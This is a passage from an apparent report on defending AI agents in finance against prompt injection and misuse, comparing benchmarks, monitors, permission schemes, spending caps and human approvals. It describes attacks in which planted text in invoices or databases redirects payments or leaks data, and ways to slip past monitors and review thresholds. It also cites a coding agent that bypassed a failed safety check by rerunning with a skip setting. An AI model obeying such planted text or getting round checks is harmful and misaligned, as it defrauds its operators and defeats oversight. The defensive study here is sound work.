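| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
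| Qwen3-235B | 35.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Gemini Flash Preview | 23.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

The middle column is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that made the agent do what the attacker wanted. It estimates the risk from a single attempt. The right-hand column is the share of vulnerabilities that at least one of eight attack techniques could exploit, which matters more if an attacker can keep trying. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, about one attack in 15 succeeded, but an attacker who tried all eight techniques could exploit about one vulnerability in four.

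The Claude models also rank differently in the two columns. Slightly more attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 than against Haiku 4.5 (about 63 compared with 57), but they involved fewer vulnerabilities (22 compared with 28). A bank that expected persistent attackers might therefore prefer Sonnet, although the gap is small and could be due to chance.

In FinVault's tests of Haiku, at least one of eight attempts succeeded against 26% of the vulnerabilities. If each attempt had an independent 6.7% chance of success, the figure would have been about 43%. It was lower because several techniques worked on some vulnerabilities, while none worked on most. That should make repairs easier, since a bank can look for the weak procedures and put fixed checks around them. However, a real attacker could reword each attack many times and would probably exploit more vulnerabilities than FinVault did with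 one attempt per technique. Locking out a user after a few suspicious requests would reduce the number of attempts, but only if the attacker could not return under another name.

Plausible stories generally worked better than technical tricks. Role-playing attacks on Qwen3-Max succeeded 64.5% of the time, compared with 41.1% for requests disguised in computer encodings. Only 0.9% of encoded attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was weakest against requests that escalated over several messages (14.0%). The researchers attribute the Claude models' results partly to caution with tools, since the models tended to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous.

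In the results from Yang, Li and colleagues, compliance and anti-money-laundering work had the highest success rate for four of the ten models, including both Claude models, and insurance had the highest for three. They nevertheless say that insurance was the most vulnerable area for most models, perhaps because insurance work involves discretion and urgent exceptions. The comparison between areas is rough, because the published scenario list places a review of insurance claims under credit.

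FinVault's attack success rates may not apply to the newer models that have since replaced all ten it tested. Within the test, Qwen3-Max did worse than the older GPT-4o, so a more recent model was not always safer. FinVault also counts every successful attack equally, whether the agent discloses one record or approves a large fraudulent loan.

### Filters and monitors

A bank can put a detector in front of the agent to flag suspicious requests. In FinVault's tests, Meta's LLaMA Guard 4 did best of the three detectors, flagging 61.1% of attacks but also 29.9% of harmless requests. Its predecessor, LLaMA Guard 3, flagged a larger share of harmless requests (43.9%) than of attacks (37.4%). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged only 12.1% of harmless requests, but it also caught only 22.1% of attacks.

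These false alarms would overwhelm most teams, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a bank's agent receives 10,000 requests a day and ten of them are attacks. At the rates above, LLaMA Guard 4 would flag six of the attacks and nearly 3,000 harmless requests, so staff would have to check about 500 flagged requests for each attack they found.

In *FINHARNESS*, published in May 2026, Jia, Liu and colleagues tried to improve on this by monitoring the agent throughout its work. Their system uses fixed rules to give a risk score to each user message and each tool call the agent proposes, based on signs such as large amounts, urgent language or a payment without prior verification. A language model then judges each proposed call before it runs. The system uses a cheap model for most calls and switches to a stronger one when the scores for the last five steps add up to more than 1.0.

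Adding up the scores helps catch attacks that look mild at every step. In one example, a user seeks approval for a loan with a doubtful invoice, and each of five steps scores 0.22. The total is 0.88 after four steps and 1.10 after the fifth, which triggers the stronger judge. The system blocks any call that a judge rates unsafe. If the verdict is uncertain, the system gives the agent the evidence, and the agent can refuse, change its plan or refer the matter to a person. In this example, the agent referred the loan to a person.

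The researchers compared FinHarness with other defences on 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests from FinVault. They adapted two of the alternatives, GuardAgent and InferAct, from general systems. The strict version of a third, LlamaFirewall, stops at any warning.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Written compliance instructions only | 38.3% | 41.1% |
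| Stronger judge at every step | 17.8% | 36.4% |
| FinHarness | 15.0% | 39.3% |
| FinHarness with the stronger judge at every step | 8.4% | 37.4% |
| LlamaFirewall, strict | 5.6% | 26.2% |
| GuardAgent, adapted | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| InferAct, adapted | 0.9% | 8.4% |

FinHarness cut the number of successful attacks from 41 to 16, and the agent approved only two fewer legitimate requests. The defences that stopped nearly every attack also blocked nearly all the legitimate work. But even without FinHarness, the agent approved only 44 of the 107 legitimate requests, so a bank could hardly have used it. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and a better one might do well at both resisting attacks and approving legitimate requests.

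Much of the benefit came from having a capable judge. FinHarness did not do significantly better against attacks than the stronger judge alone, but it cost less to run because it used that judge for only about a fifth of the steps it reviewed.

The detector also has to suit the attack. One LlamaFirewall component looks for wording typical of prompt injection. It flagged none of the 311 steps it scanned during the attacks, because FinVault's attackers used plausible business stories instead.

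The timing of the check matters most for payments. When Jia and colleagues moved it to after each tool call, the agent approved more legitimate requests (46.7%), because the judge could take the result into account. But 19.6% of attacks succeeded, and the check came only after the call had taken effect. A later check may be tolerable for an agent that only looks up records inside the bank, but an agent that releases payments may already have sent the money.

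On a separate set of attacks, direct injection succeeded 25.0% of the time against FinHarness and 8.3% of the time against a low-cost judge alone, though this comparison covers only 24 attacks. The researchers ran each case once and did not test an attacker who knew the rules. Such an attacker might insert harmless steps between risky ones to keep the five-step total below the threshold.

Monitoring only the agent does not protect against a thief with a stolen token. Developers can also defend against hidden instructions by designing an agent so that untrusted text never reaches its powerful tools.

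### Cases and exercises in finance in 2026

A speaker from Lloyds, a large UK bank, said, "We did see evidence of agent hijack," according to Steelwise's *What Lloyds Bank actually does when it deploys an AI agent*. Steelwise takes this to mean that prompt injection had made an agent in the bank's own systems act for an attacker. It is unclear from the remark whether the attacker was a criminal or one of the bank's testers, and Steelwise mentions no loss. Lloyds tests its agents with automated attacks and collects about 7 billion log entries a year, which Steelwise considers necessary to tell a hijacked agent from normal activity.

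Officials have focused on suppliers that many firms share. In August, FSB chair Andrew Bailey warned that dependence on a few providers made system-wide disruption more likely. According to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, he urged firms to prepare for disruption at several firms at once or in technology they share.

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* describes how this might happen even if large firms improve their defences. An attacker could compromise a smaller supplier, or the supplier could shut down as a precaution, and either event could interrupt several institutions at once. The Drift theft was similar, although it exposed data and did not halt services.

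AI may also shorten the time between a break-in and the theft of a useful token. The Bank of England cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which leading models completed multi-stage attacks on small simulated company networks. In a separate task, GPT-5.5 analysed a piece of software in under 11 minutes, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show that the models could reliably break into a well-defended bank.

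In October 2026, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group ran an exercise in which the UK financial sector rehearsed for disruption at a global cloud computing provider, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Older contingency plans may overlook how such a disruption could affect AI agents. If a bank's agents and the system that cancels their tokens both depend on the same provider, staff might be unable to withdraw the agents' access when they suspect an intruder.

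The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* explores a similar disruption in more depth. This year's round, which began in April, examines the failure of a cloud provider and other third parties. Participation is voluntary, and the Bank plans to publish its general findings in summer 2027.

Neither scenario specifically tests an intruder using an AI agent's permissions. An exercise planned for December will cover how the authorities would handle several simultaneous incidents involving advanced AI, and the 2027 stress test is due to include an advanced AI scenario. Business Quarter reports a survey by the Bank and the FCA in which 88% of responding firms expected the cyber capabilities of advanced AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the following two years.

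## Narrowing what an agent can do

A bank can limit the damage from a future intrusion by removing permissions the agent's task does not need. This also blocks some model errors and some payments based on false data. The measurements below come from simulations, mostly a test called AgentDojo. It has agents carry out 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and workplace chat while exposed to text planted to redirect them.

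### Scoping a payment agent step by step

Suppose the payment agent reads supplier invoices, checks them against the ledger and releases the payments. Its developers set it up by copying a payments clerk's role.

The bank starts by giving the agent its own identity. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, recommends keeping this identity separate from the identity of the employee who requested the work, and logging both.

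The bank then lists the tools the task needs: one to read invoices, one to read the ledger and one to make payments. The agent should be unable to reach anything else, including functions nobody told it about. FINOS warns that a customer service agent meant to look up balances might discover a payment interface and use it.

Limiting which tools an agent can use is not enough, because a harmful call may use the same tool as a proper one. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and raise a standing rent payment. An attacker has inserted an instruction in the notice to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker's account. Both calls use the tool that updates scheduled payments, so only a rule about the tool's inputs can separate them. For the payment agent, the bank could require every payment to match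 an unpaid order and have the payment system take the account number from the supplier's file.

The agent needs to read the ledger but not change it, so the bank connects it through a read-only account. A software update can remove this restriction. OpenAI notes that a read-only connector may gain a write action, and advises firms to block new functions until someone reviews them.

OpenAI describes an arrangement in which each task has its own access token, tied to the agent and to whoever requested the work. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each valid for one system and one kind of action. Someone who steals the credential for reading invoices cannot use it to pay anyone. Short lifetimes help less against a fast attacker. In the earlier worked example of an intrusion, the attacker took £15 million in 10 minutes, well within the life of a one-hour token.

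If the agent hands invoices to a sub-agent, the sub-agent gets a credential that only lets it read one invoice. Some types of credential enforce this by letting the holder pass on fewer permissions than it has, but never more.

Finally, software outside the model has to check each tool call before it runs. OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so the payment system itself should reject a bad payment. Prompts are a weaker safeguard. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) found that no prompting-based defence fully removed the risk in financial tasks.

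| Permission | Before | After | Faults the change bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Copy of a clerk's role | Its own account, with nothing inherited | Model error, intrusion |
| Tools | All the clerk's functions, including refunds | Read invoices, read the ledger, pay | Model error, intrusion |
| Payments | Any account, any amount | Account on file, amount of a matching unpaid order | Model error, false data, intrusion |
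| Ledger | Read and edit | Read only | Model error, intrusion |
| Token | One token that works for a year | One-hour tokens, each for one system | Intrusion |
| Sub-agent | Same token as the payment agent | Can read one invoice | Model error, intrusion |
| Checks | Instructions in the prompt | Payment system and ledger reject calls outside these limits | All three |

Shorter token lifetimes don't prevent an agent's mistakes, because an agent that misreads an invoice still has a valid token. The matching rule stops a false invoice only if the ledger is right. If someone has put a matching false order in the ledger, the payment goes through.

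### Checking each call before it runs

A bank can write fixed rules for an agent that only pays invoices, but an agent that does many kinds of task needs different rules for each one. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write these rules. Each rule names a tool and the inputs it may receive, and ordinary software blocks any tool call that no rule allows.

The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules allow anything the old ones did not. Rules that only narrow the agent's access take effect at once, but someone must approve any that widen it.

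For example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail and post to Slack, and the user approves. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the rules automatically narrow to allow posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains hidden instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if these fool the model into proposing an email-sending tool, adding it would widen access, and the user can refuse.

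Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% without a noticeable loss of completed tasks, even though every rule change that widened the agent's access was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes widened access, so a reviewer would have had few to check. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

A low attack success rate can flatter a defence, because an attack also fails if the agent ignores the planted text. Sharma and colleagues therefore left the agent out. They generated thousands of calls that AgentDojo's tasks did not need and asked each defence whether it would allow them. They weighted the calls by potential harm, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible payment:

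access left open = weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all unneeded calls

| Defence | Access left open | Needed calls allowed | Tasks completed, without → with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact list of tools and inputs | 0.2% | 91% | Not tested |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96% | 85.6% → 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70% | 86.6% → 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90% | 87.6% → 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 72% | 85.6% → 50.5% |
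| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 92.4% → 89.0% |
| List of tools only | 35.5% | 100% | Not tested |

The researchers built the two lists from the test's own answers, so the lists are reference points rather than real defences. Restricting inputs as well as tools cut the access left open from 35.5% to 0.2%, which shows how much the inputs matter. The other defences relied on Claude Sonnet 5 to write the rules or judge the calls.

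The differences in open access among Permission Assistant, CaMeL, Progent and AC4A are within the margin of error, but agents completed 37 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks with AC4A than with Progent. In the rent example, Progent allowed the correct new amount of 1,200 but also allowed 12,000, so an error of one decimal place would have gone through.

### Keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools

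Progent limits what an agent can do after it has read an attacker's text. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, prevents that text from reaching the model that plans the work.

CaMeL uses two language models. The planning model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program of the steps to take. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as an invoice, but it has no tools and can only return values, such as an amount. Ordinary software then runs the program. Instructions hidden in the invoice might make the quarantined model return a wrong amount, but cannot add a step to the program.

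A wrong value can still do harm if the program already includes a payment. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks those tags against the firm's policies before each tool call. A bank could use these checks to refuse any payment whose account number came from an invoice.

These policies can block a lot of ordinary work. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs with the policies off, but only 18 with them on. An occasional attack succeeded when the policies were off, while none succeeded in the runs that finished with them on.

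The fixed program provides much of the protection even without policies. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needed a step that a normal program for the task would not contain. But a vague request can remove this protection. When the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planning model sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the attacker's text could determine which tool ran.

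CaMeL's protection also weakens when agents pass work to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each using CaMeL, in which a coordinating agent gets data from a database agent and sends it through a notification agent. A user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but an attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent copied the summary, including that instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

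The researchers propose sending instructions and data separately, so that the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that splits the work among several agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with their method. These tests used no policies, so they measure only whether an attacker can change an agent's steps.

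On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The remedy lowered completion for those two models by less than one additional point. CaMeL may therefore reduce task completion less in models that plan better.

Old attacks are becoming a poor test of these defences, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of AgentDojo's attacks with no defence. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) generated new attacks, which succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% of the time against CaMeL. However, agents using CaMeL completed only 27.5% of their work. With another defence, PromptArmor, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 90% of their work. The percentages suggest a test of only about 40 cases, so the five-point difference in attack success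 between the two defences may amount to two attacks.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A firm can also keep untrusted text and powerful tools apart without CaMeL's machinery. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and says that an agent should have at most two of them in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally.

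An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision by a person or another reliable check. The rule applies until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

The payment agent has all three properties, since it reads outsiders' invoices, sees suppliers' bank details and sends money. The bank could remove the first property by accepting invoices only through a portal where suppliers fill in fixed fields, or the third by having staff release the payments. Splitting the agent in two may not help if one half passes the invoice text to the other, as the job-applicant attack showed.

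The rule is easy to apply at the design stage, but it depends only on the kinds of access an agent has, not the amounts. An agent that can pay £100 and one that can pay £1 million both have the third property. Meta supports the rule with hypothetical examples rather than measurements. It also says the rule supplements least privilege and does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

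### Charging an agent for access

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, published in October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues propose letting an agent's access grow and shrink during a task. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can add more, up to a limit its owner has set. Each added permission expires and uses part of a budget that refills over time. If the budget runs out, a separate program called the issuer withdraws all the added permissions. However much budget remains, the issuer also refuses certain combinations of permissions, such as those that would give the agent all three properties in the Rule of Two.

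The cost per minute is:

s × the sum of (h × w) over all borrowed permissions

Here w measures how powerful a permission is, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. Under the Rule of Two, s is 1.5 when the agent has had one of the three properties and 3 when it has had two. A property counts for the whole session, even after the agent gives the permission back, because the agent may remember what it read.

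These prices make privilege part of the agent's planning. Before choosing a tool, the agent sees what the extra access would cost. It also sees what its unused permissions are costing and can return them early. In the paper's example, a coding agent has to fix a bug. Reading the code costs 1.5 units a minute, and reading and writing it costs 12. The agent reads for six minutes, borrows write access for another six and then returns both permissions, at a total cost of 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240.

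In another example, the agent follows planted instructions to collect its user's private code and publish it. It borrows access to eight private projects, one after another, and the charge rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, until its budget cannot cover a ninth. The issuer twice refuses to let it publish, so the code does not get out, but the agent has still read all eight projects.

The paper takes its examples from a short simulation with illustrative numbers. It reports no experiments and leaves open whether real agents would respond to the prices. The budget and the forbidden combinations would still constrain an agent that ignored the prices, provided that all its access passes through the issuer and someone has labelled every permission correctly. A bank whose tool servers keep their own credentials would struggle to route all access through the issuer.

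Rationing access by time also works poorly for payments. Under the paper's settings, an agent could have write access for up to 20 minutes, long enough for the payment agent described earlier to send 600 payments. Parkinson and colleagues say that irreversible actions should be forbidden or need approval each time.

### Labelling tools compared with instructing the agent

In another October 2026 paper, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran eight models on ToolPrivBench, the earlier test of tool choice in which ordinary tools fail once and then work.

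The researchers compared several versions of the same test. In one, each tool's description ended with a label such as "administer, cost 9/10". In another, they left out the labels and instructed the agent to use the minimum necessary permissions, and to retry a failed tool or try others at the same level before using a more powerful one. A third version combined the labels and the instruction. As a control, they replaced the privilege labels with each tool's typical response time. The agent could use powerful tools in every version.

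The results for Qwen3.5-397B, which gained the most from the combination, show what changed:

| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Used one only after trying them all | Completed the task with ordinary tools only | Did not complete the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 36.2% | 19.5% | 1.8% |
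| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 5.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 7.0% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 9.6% |

The labels halved the premature use of powerful tools, but mostly by delaying it. The agent tried each ordinary tool once and, when all had failed, used a powerful one, although retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. Adding response times as text did not help, so the content of the labels mattered and not just the extra text.

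On DeepSeek-v3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, labels reduced premature use about as much as the instruction did. But on all eight models, the instruction led to a larger share of tasks being completed with ordinary tools alone than labels did. Adding labels to the instruction raised that share further on five models, but lowered it on GPT-5.2 (from 68.9% to 65.8%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (from 30.0% to 20.0%).

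The test favored the instruction, which told agents to retry, because every ordinary tool worked on the second attempt. A real tool might stay broken for hours. The test also favored the labels, because their costs separated ordinary from powerful tools perfectly in every scenario. Two small models still benefited when 30% of the costs were random, which suggests that labels need not be exact. It also suggests that an agent may follow a wrong label, so an attacker who can edit tool descriptions could mislead the agent.

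A firm can add labels and an instruction with little effort. But even when given both, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios, so the firm would still have to remove the powerful tools that a task does not need.

### The costs of narrower access

The most visible drawback of restricting an agent is that it blocks some legitimate work. Some of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and make a payment based on it, which is impossible under a strict rule against acting on untrusted data. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, whose planning model can make exceptions by marking such data as trusted before the agent reads it. With Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with these exceptions and 30 without them. Of 1,296 attacks on Randori across three models, only two succeeded, and both relied on an exception.

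Staff also have to maintain the rules by recording what each tool does and reviewing it again when it changes. CaMeL needs more documentation than most agents because its planning model needs a description of each tool's output format in advance. Having a model write the rules saves labour but makes them less predictable. When Sharma and colleagues repeated their test with identical inputs, the defences gave the same verdict on only about 91% to 98% of calls. An agent could therefore refuse a payment it allowed the day before.

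When controls block their work, people ask for exceptions or go around the controls. OpenAI warns that making legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed tools. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that a firm regularly review the log of borrowed permissions, so that the owner can add those the agent often needs and remove those it never uses. They caution that even if each addition is reasonable, together they can give the agent excessive access.

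These drawbacks are probably smallest for an agent that does one repetitive job. The payment agent needs the same three tools every day, and staff can write its rules by hand. The drawbacks are larger for a general office assistant, which needs different tools for different requests.

### Wrong actions within the permitted range

Even with every change in the before-and-after table, the payment agent can still make a bad payment. The earlier mistake of reading "clear" as "pay" would pass every check, because the payment matches an unpaid order. If a fraudster has persuaded a clerk to change a supplier's bank details, the agent pays the fraudster because the fraudster's account is now the one on file. A thief with the agent's token could not send money to a new account, but could pay genuine invoices that the bank meant to leave unpaid.

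OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the firm to a new contract. A bank could prevent this by requiring an existing order for every payment, but only if someone has foreseen the problem.

The two successful attacks on Randori were of this kind. The user told the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it, but the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. The agent used the correct tool for its task but paid the wrong person. Garby and colleagues report that the same attack had succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. Removing the agent's permission to pay would have stopped the attack but also prevented the agent from doing its job, so a firm has to contain such losses with spending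 limits and human approval.

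## Spending limits, approvals and stop controls

A bank can limit the losses that narrower permissions cannot prevent by capping what the agent spends, having people approve some of its payments and keeping a way to stop it. Most of the evidence on limits comes from securities trading, where the law has required them for more than a decade, while most of the evidence on approvals comes from coding agents.

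### What each control counts

| Control | What the system counts | Where to enforce it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | Value of one payment | Payment system | The agent splits a large payment |
| Cap per period | Total value over a day or week | The account the money leaves | Each agent has a separate count |
| Cap on new payees | Value sent to accounts the bank has not paid before | Payment system, by account number | The system goes by supplier name, and someone edits the bank details |
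| Rate limit | Actions per minute | Payment system or tool server | A few very large payments stay under it |
| Position limit | Shares held or sold short, plus open orders | Order system, using the broker's records | The count leaves out orders still waiting to trade |
| Dual authorisation | Separate approvers | Payment system | The second approver copies the first |
| Automatic halt | Rejected or repeated actions | Outside the agent's own software | The agent restarts with the count at zero |
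| Manual stop control | Nothing, since a person decides | Token issuer and every connected system | Staff act late or stop only part of the agent |

Dual authorisation requires two separate approvers to agree before an action takes effect. The second approver should not be another agent running on the same model.

Whether a cap holds also depends on when the system updates the total spent. Suppose an agent has £10,000 left under its daily cap and sends five payments of £8,000 at once. If the payment system checks all five before it updates the total, they all pass, and £40,000 leaves the account. To prevent this, the system has to add each accepted payment to the total before it checks the next one.

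### Split payments and separate agents

Suppose staff must review any payment above £5,000. When an agent tries to pay an invoice for £48,000, the payment system holds it for review. The agent then finishes its task by sending ten payments of £4,800, which nobody reviews.

An AI agent may try to bypass a control even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent whose command to release new software failed a safety check. The agent tried again with a setting that skipped the check.

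The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, has addressed the same problem in trading. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that traders should not be able to get round a limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Trading algorithms also split large orders for legitimate reasons, so ESMA expects firms to check the original order, each part and the running total. Checking the running total catches an algorithm stuck in a loop that keeps trading. A bank could similarly link every payment to its invoice and reject any payment that would take the total paid above the amount owed.

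Agents can also exceed a limit together while each stays within its own, and a cap on a shared account does not help if they pay from different accounts. Suppose a bank's supplier, refund and treasury agents have separate accounts, and each may send up to £200,000 a day to new payees. An intruder who controls all three could use each to send £150,000 to the same new payee, for a total of £450,000. To prevent this, the bank would have to apply the limit to the total that all its agents send to each recipient.

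The *Market Access Rule* from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, criticises firms for a similar weakness, relying on several stand-alone controls without looking at a customer's total activity. Stephen T's *Response to Consultation* (2026), a submission to the FSB from an independent fraud specialist, adds that a limit has to cover every channel an agent can use, because an attacker will choose the least controlled one. It also warns that an agent's activity across several banks, which no single bank can see in full, may look harmless to each of them but not in total.

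### Setting a daily cap from a tolerable loss

A firm can work backwards from the loss it is willing to bear:

daily cap = L ÷ (D × (1 − q))

Here L is the largest net loss the firm will tolerate, D is the number of days that misuse could continue before someone stops it, and q, as before, is the share of the money the firm recovers. Suppose a bank will tolerate a loss of £300,000 and expects to stop any misuse within two days and recover 25% of the money. The cap is £300,000 ÷ (2 × 0.75), or £200,000 a day.

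If the count resets at midnight, that cap is too high, because two days of misuse from Monday evening to Wednesday evening would fall on three calendar dates. The intruder could take £600,000, and the bank would lose £450,000 after recoveries. The bank could instead count payments over the previous 24 hours, or lower the cap to about £133,000.

The recovery rate is the least certain input. If the bank recovers nothing, the cap has to fall to £150,000 even with a 24-hour count. Faster detection allows a higher cap. If staff compare payments with invoices every evening and D falls to one day, the original cap doubles to £400,000.

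The bank then has to compare the resulting cap with the agent's normal payments. An agent that pays suppliers £3 million a day could not operate under a £200,000 cap. The bank could apply the cap only to riskier payments, such as those to new payees or to suppliers whose bank details have recently changed. If those payments do not exceed £60,000 on a normal day, a cap near £60,000 would be better than £200,000, because the higher limit would mainly help a thief.

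Caps can also drift upwards. FINRA has found brokers that changed limits during the day without approval or did not make sure that temporary increases ended. It recommends documenting each increase and then restoring the original limit.

### Two models from securities trading

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 and later applied it to Knight Capital. Under *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) of the Code of Federal Regulations, a broker with access to an exchange must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also reject orders that have unreasonable prices or sizes or appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep its financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control" and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

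The rule does not specify limits. In 2014, SEC staff said that choosing a threshold requires "reasonable business judgment", according to a summary on Mondaq. This lets a small broker set a lower limit than a large one, but it also lets a firm choose a limit too high to stop anything. FINRA reports finding firms whose thresholds were unreasonable for their business, and firms that let an exchange set the thresholds for them.

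The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2016) contains Regulatory Technical Standard 6, or Standard 6, which applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm and is more specific about how the controls must work. Before a firm deploys an algorithm, it must set limits on the number of instruments and trading venues the algorithm can use, on the price, value and number of its orders, and on the positions it can build up. The firm must also count every order against its limits as soon as it sends the order, which closes the gap that let the five simultaneous payments through.

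Standard 6 also requires the trading system to switch off automatically after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm's monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.

The firm must have "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue. To use it selectively, staff have to know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. The firm must also be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading. Once a year, it has to test whether its systems and controls can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

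ESMA divides limits into hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and soft blocks, which warn the trader but let the order proceed. The distinction mattered at Citigroup on 2 May 2022, when, according to the FCA, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created a $444 billion order through an input error. Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, and the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake.

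The Bank of England found that Citigroup's system produced 711 alerts for a trader's order, in a single pop-up window that showed 18 at a time. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, and the trader could override the other 646 without reading them all. A hard block on the order's total value would have stopped the whole order, but Citigroup had none. No AI agent was involved, but such a block would work the same way on an agent's order.

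### What carries over to language-model agents

Most of the numerical limits carry over to AI agents, because they apply to the order or payment regardless of who or what produced it. Standard 6 may already apply to some trading agents. ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if an algorithm sets any parameter of an order, such as its size, even if a trader approves the order before it goes out. An agent that only suggests an investment to a trader would fall outside the definition if the trade is not executed by algorithm. ESMA also tells firms to consider the risks of trading signals from generative AI when they set their limits.

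Other parts are harder to apply to AI agents. Under Standard 6, a firm counts how many times it has applied a trading strategy, but a language-model agent can reach the same result through different steps each time. A bank would do better to count the money leaving an account than the calls to a particular tool. Price limits work because shares have a market price. A supplier payment has no market price, so the bank needs to compare it with a purchase order, and an email containing customer records has no amount to cap.

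The kill function also depends on orders waiting at an exchange. A payment agent may have nothing to cancel, because each payment leaves as soon as the agent releases it. A bank could hold payments to new payees for an hour so that there is time to cancel them, though those suppliers would be paid later.

Standard 6 requires a firm to test an algorithm before deployment and again after a substantial change. This testing also gives less assurance for a language model, because its response can change with the wording of an invoice. A model that passes on one set of invoices may still fail on the next. Neither legal text covers agents that pay suppliers or settle insurance claims, so a firm would have to adopt these limits for them by choice or under other rules.

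### Why reviewers approve by habit

Human approval protects a bank only if the reviewer examines the request, and evidence from coding agents suggests that people often do not. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the coding agent's permission requests.

A research firm hired by Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request by giving 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which behaviour the study was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

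Anthropic's automated check, a language model that reviews each proposed action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People caught six of the commands it missed, so adding human review of every action would have raised the total only to 943.

Dual authorisation would help somewhat. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of dangerous requests, and neither influenced the other, together they would catch about 25%. The figure would be lower if the second reviewer trusted the first.

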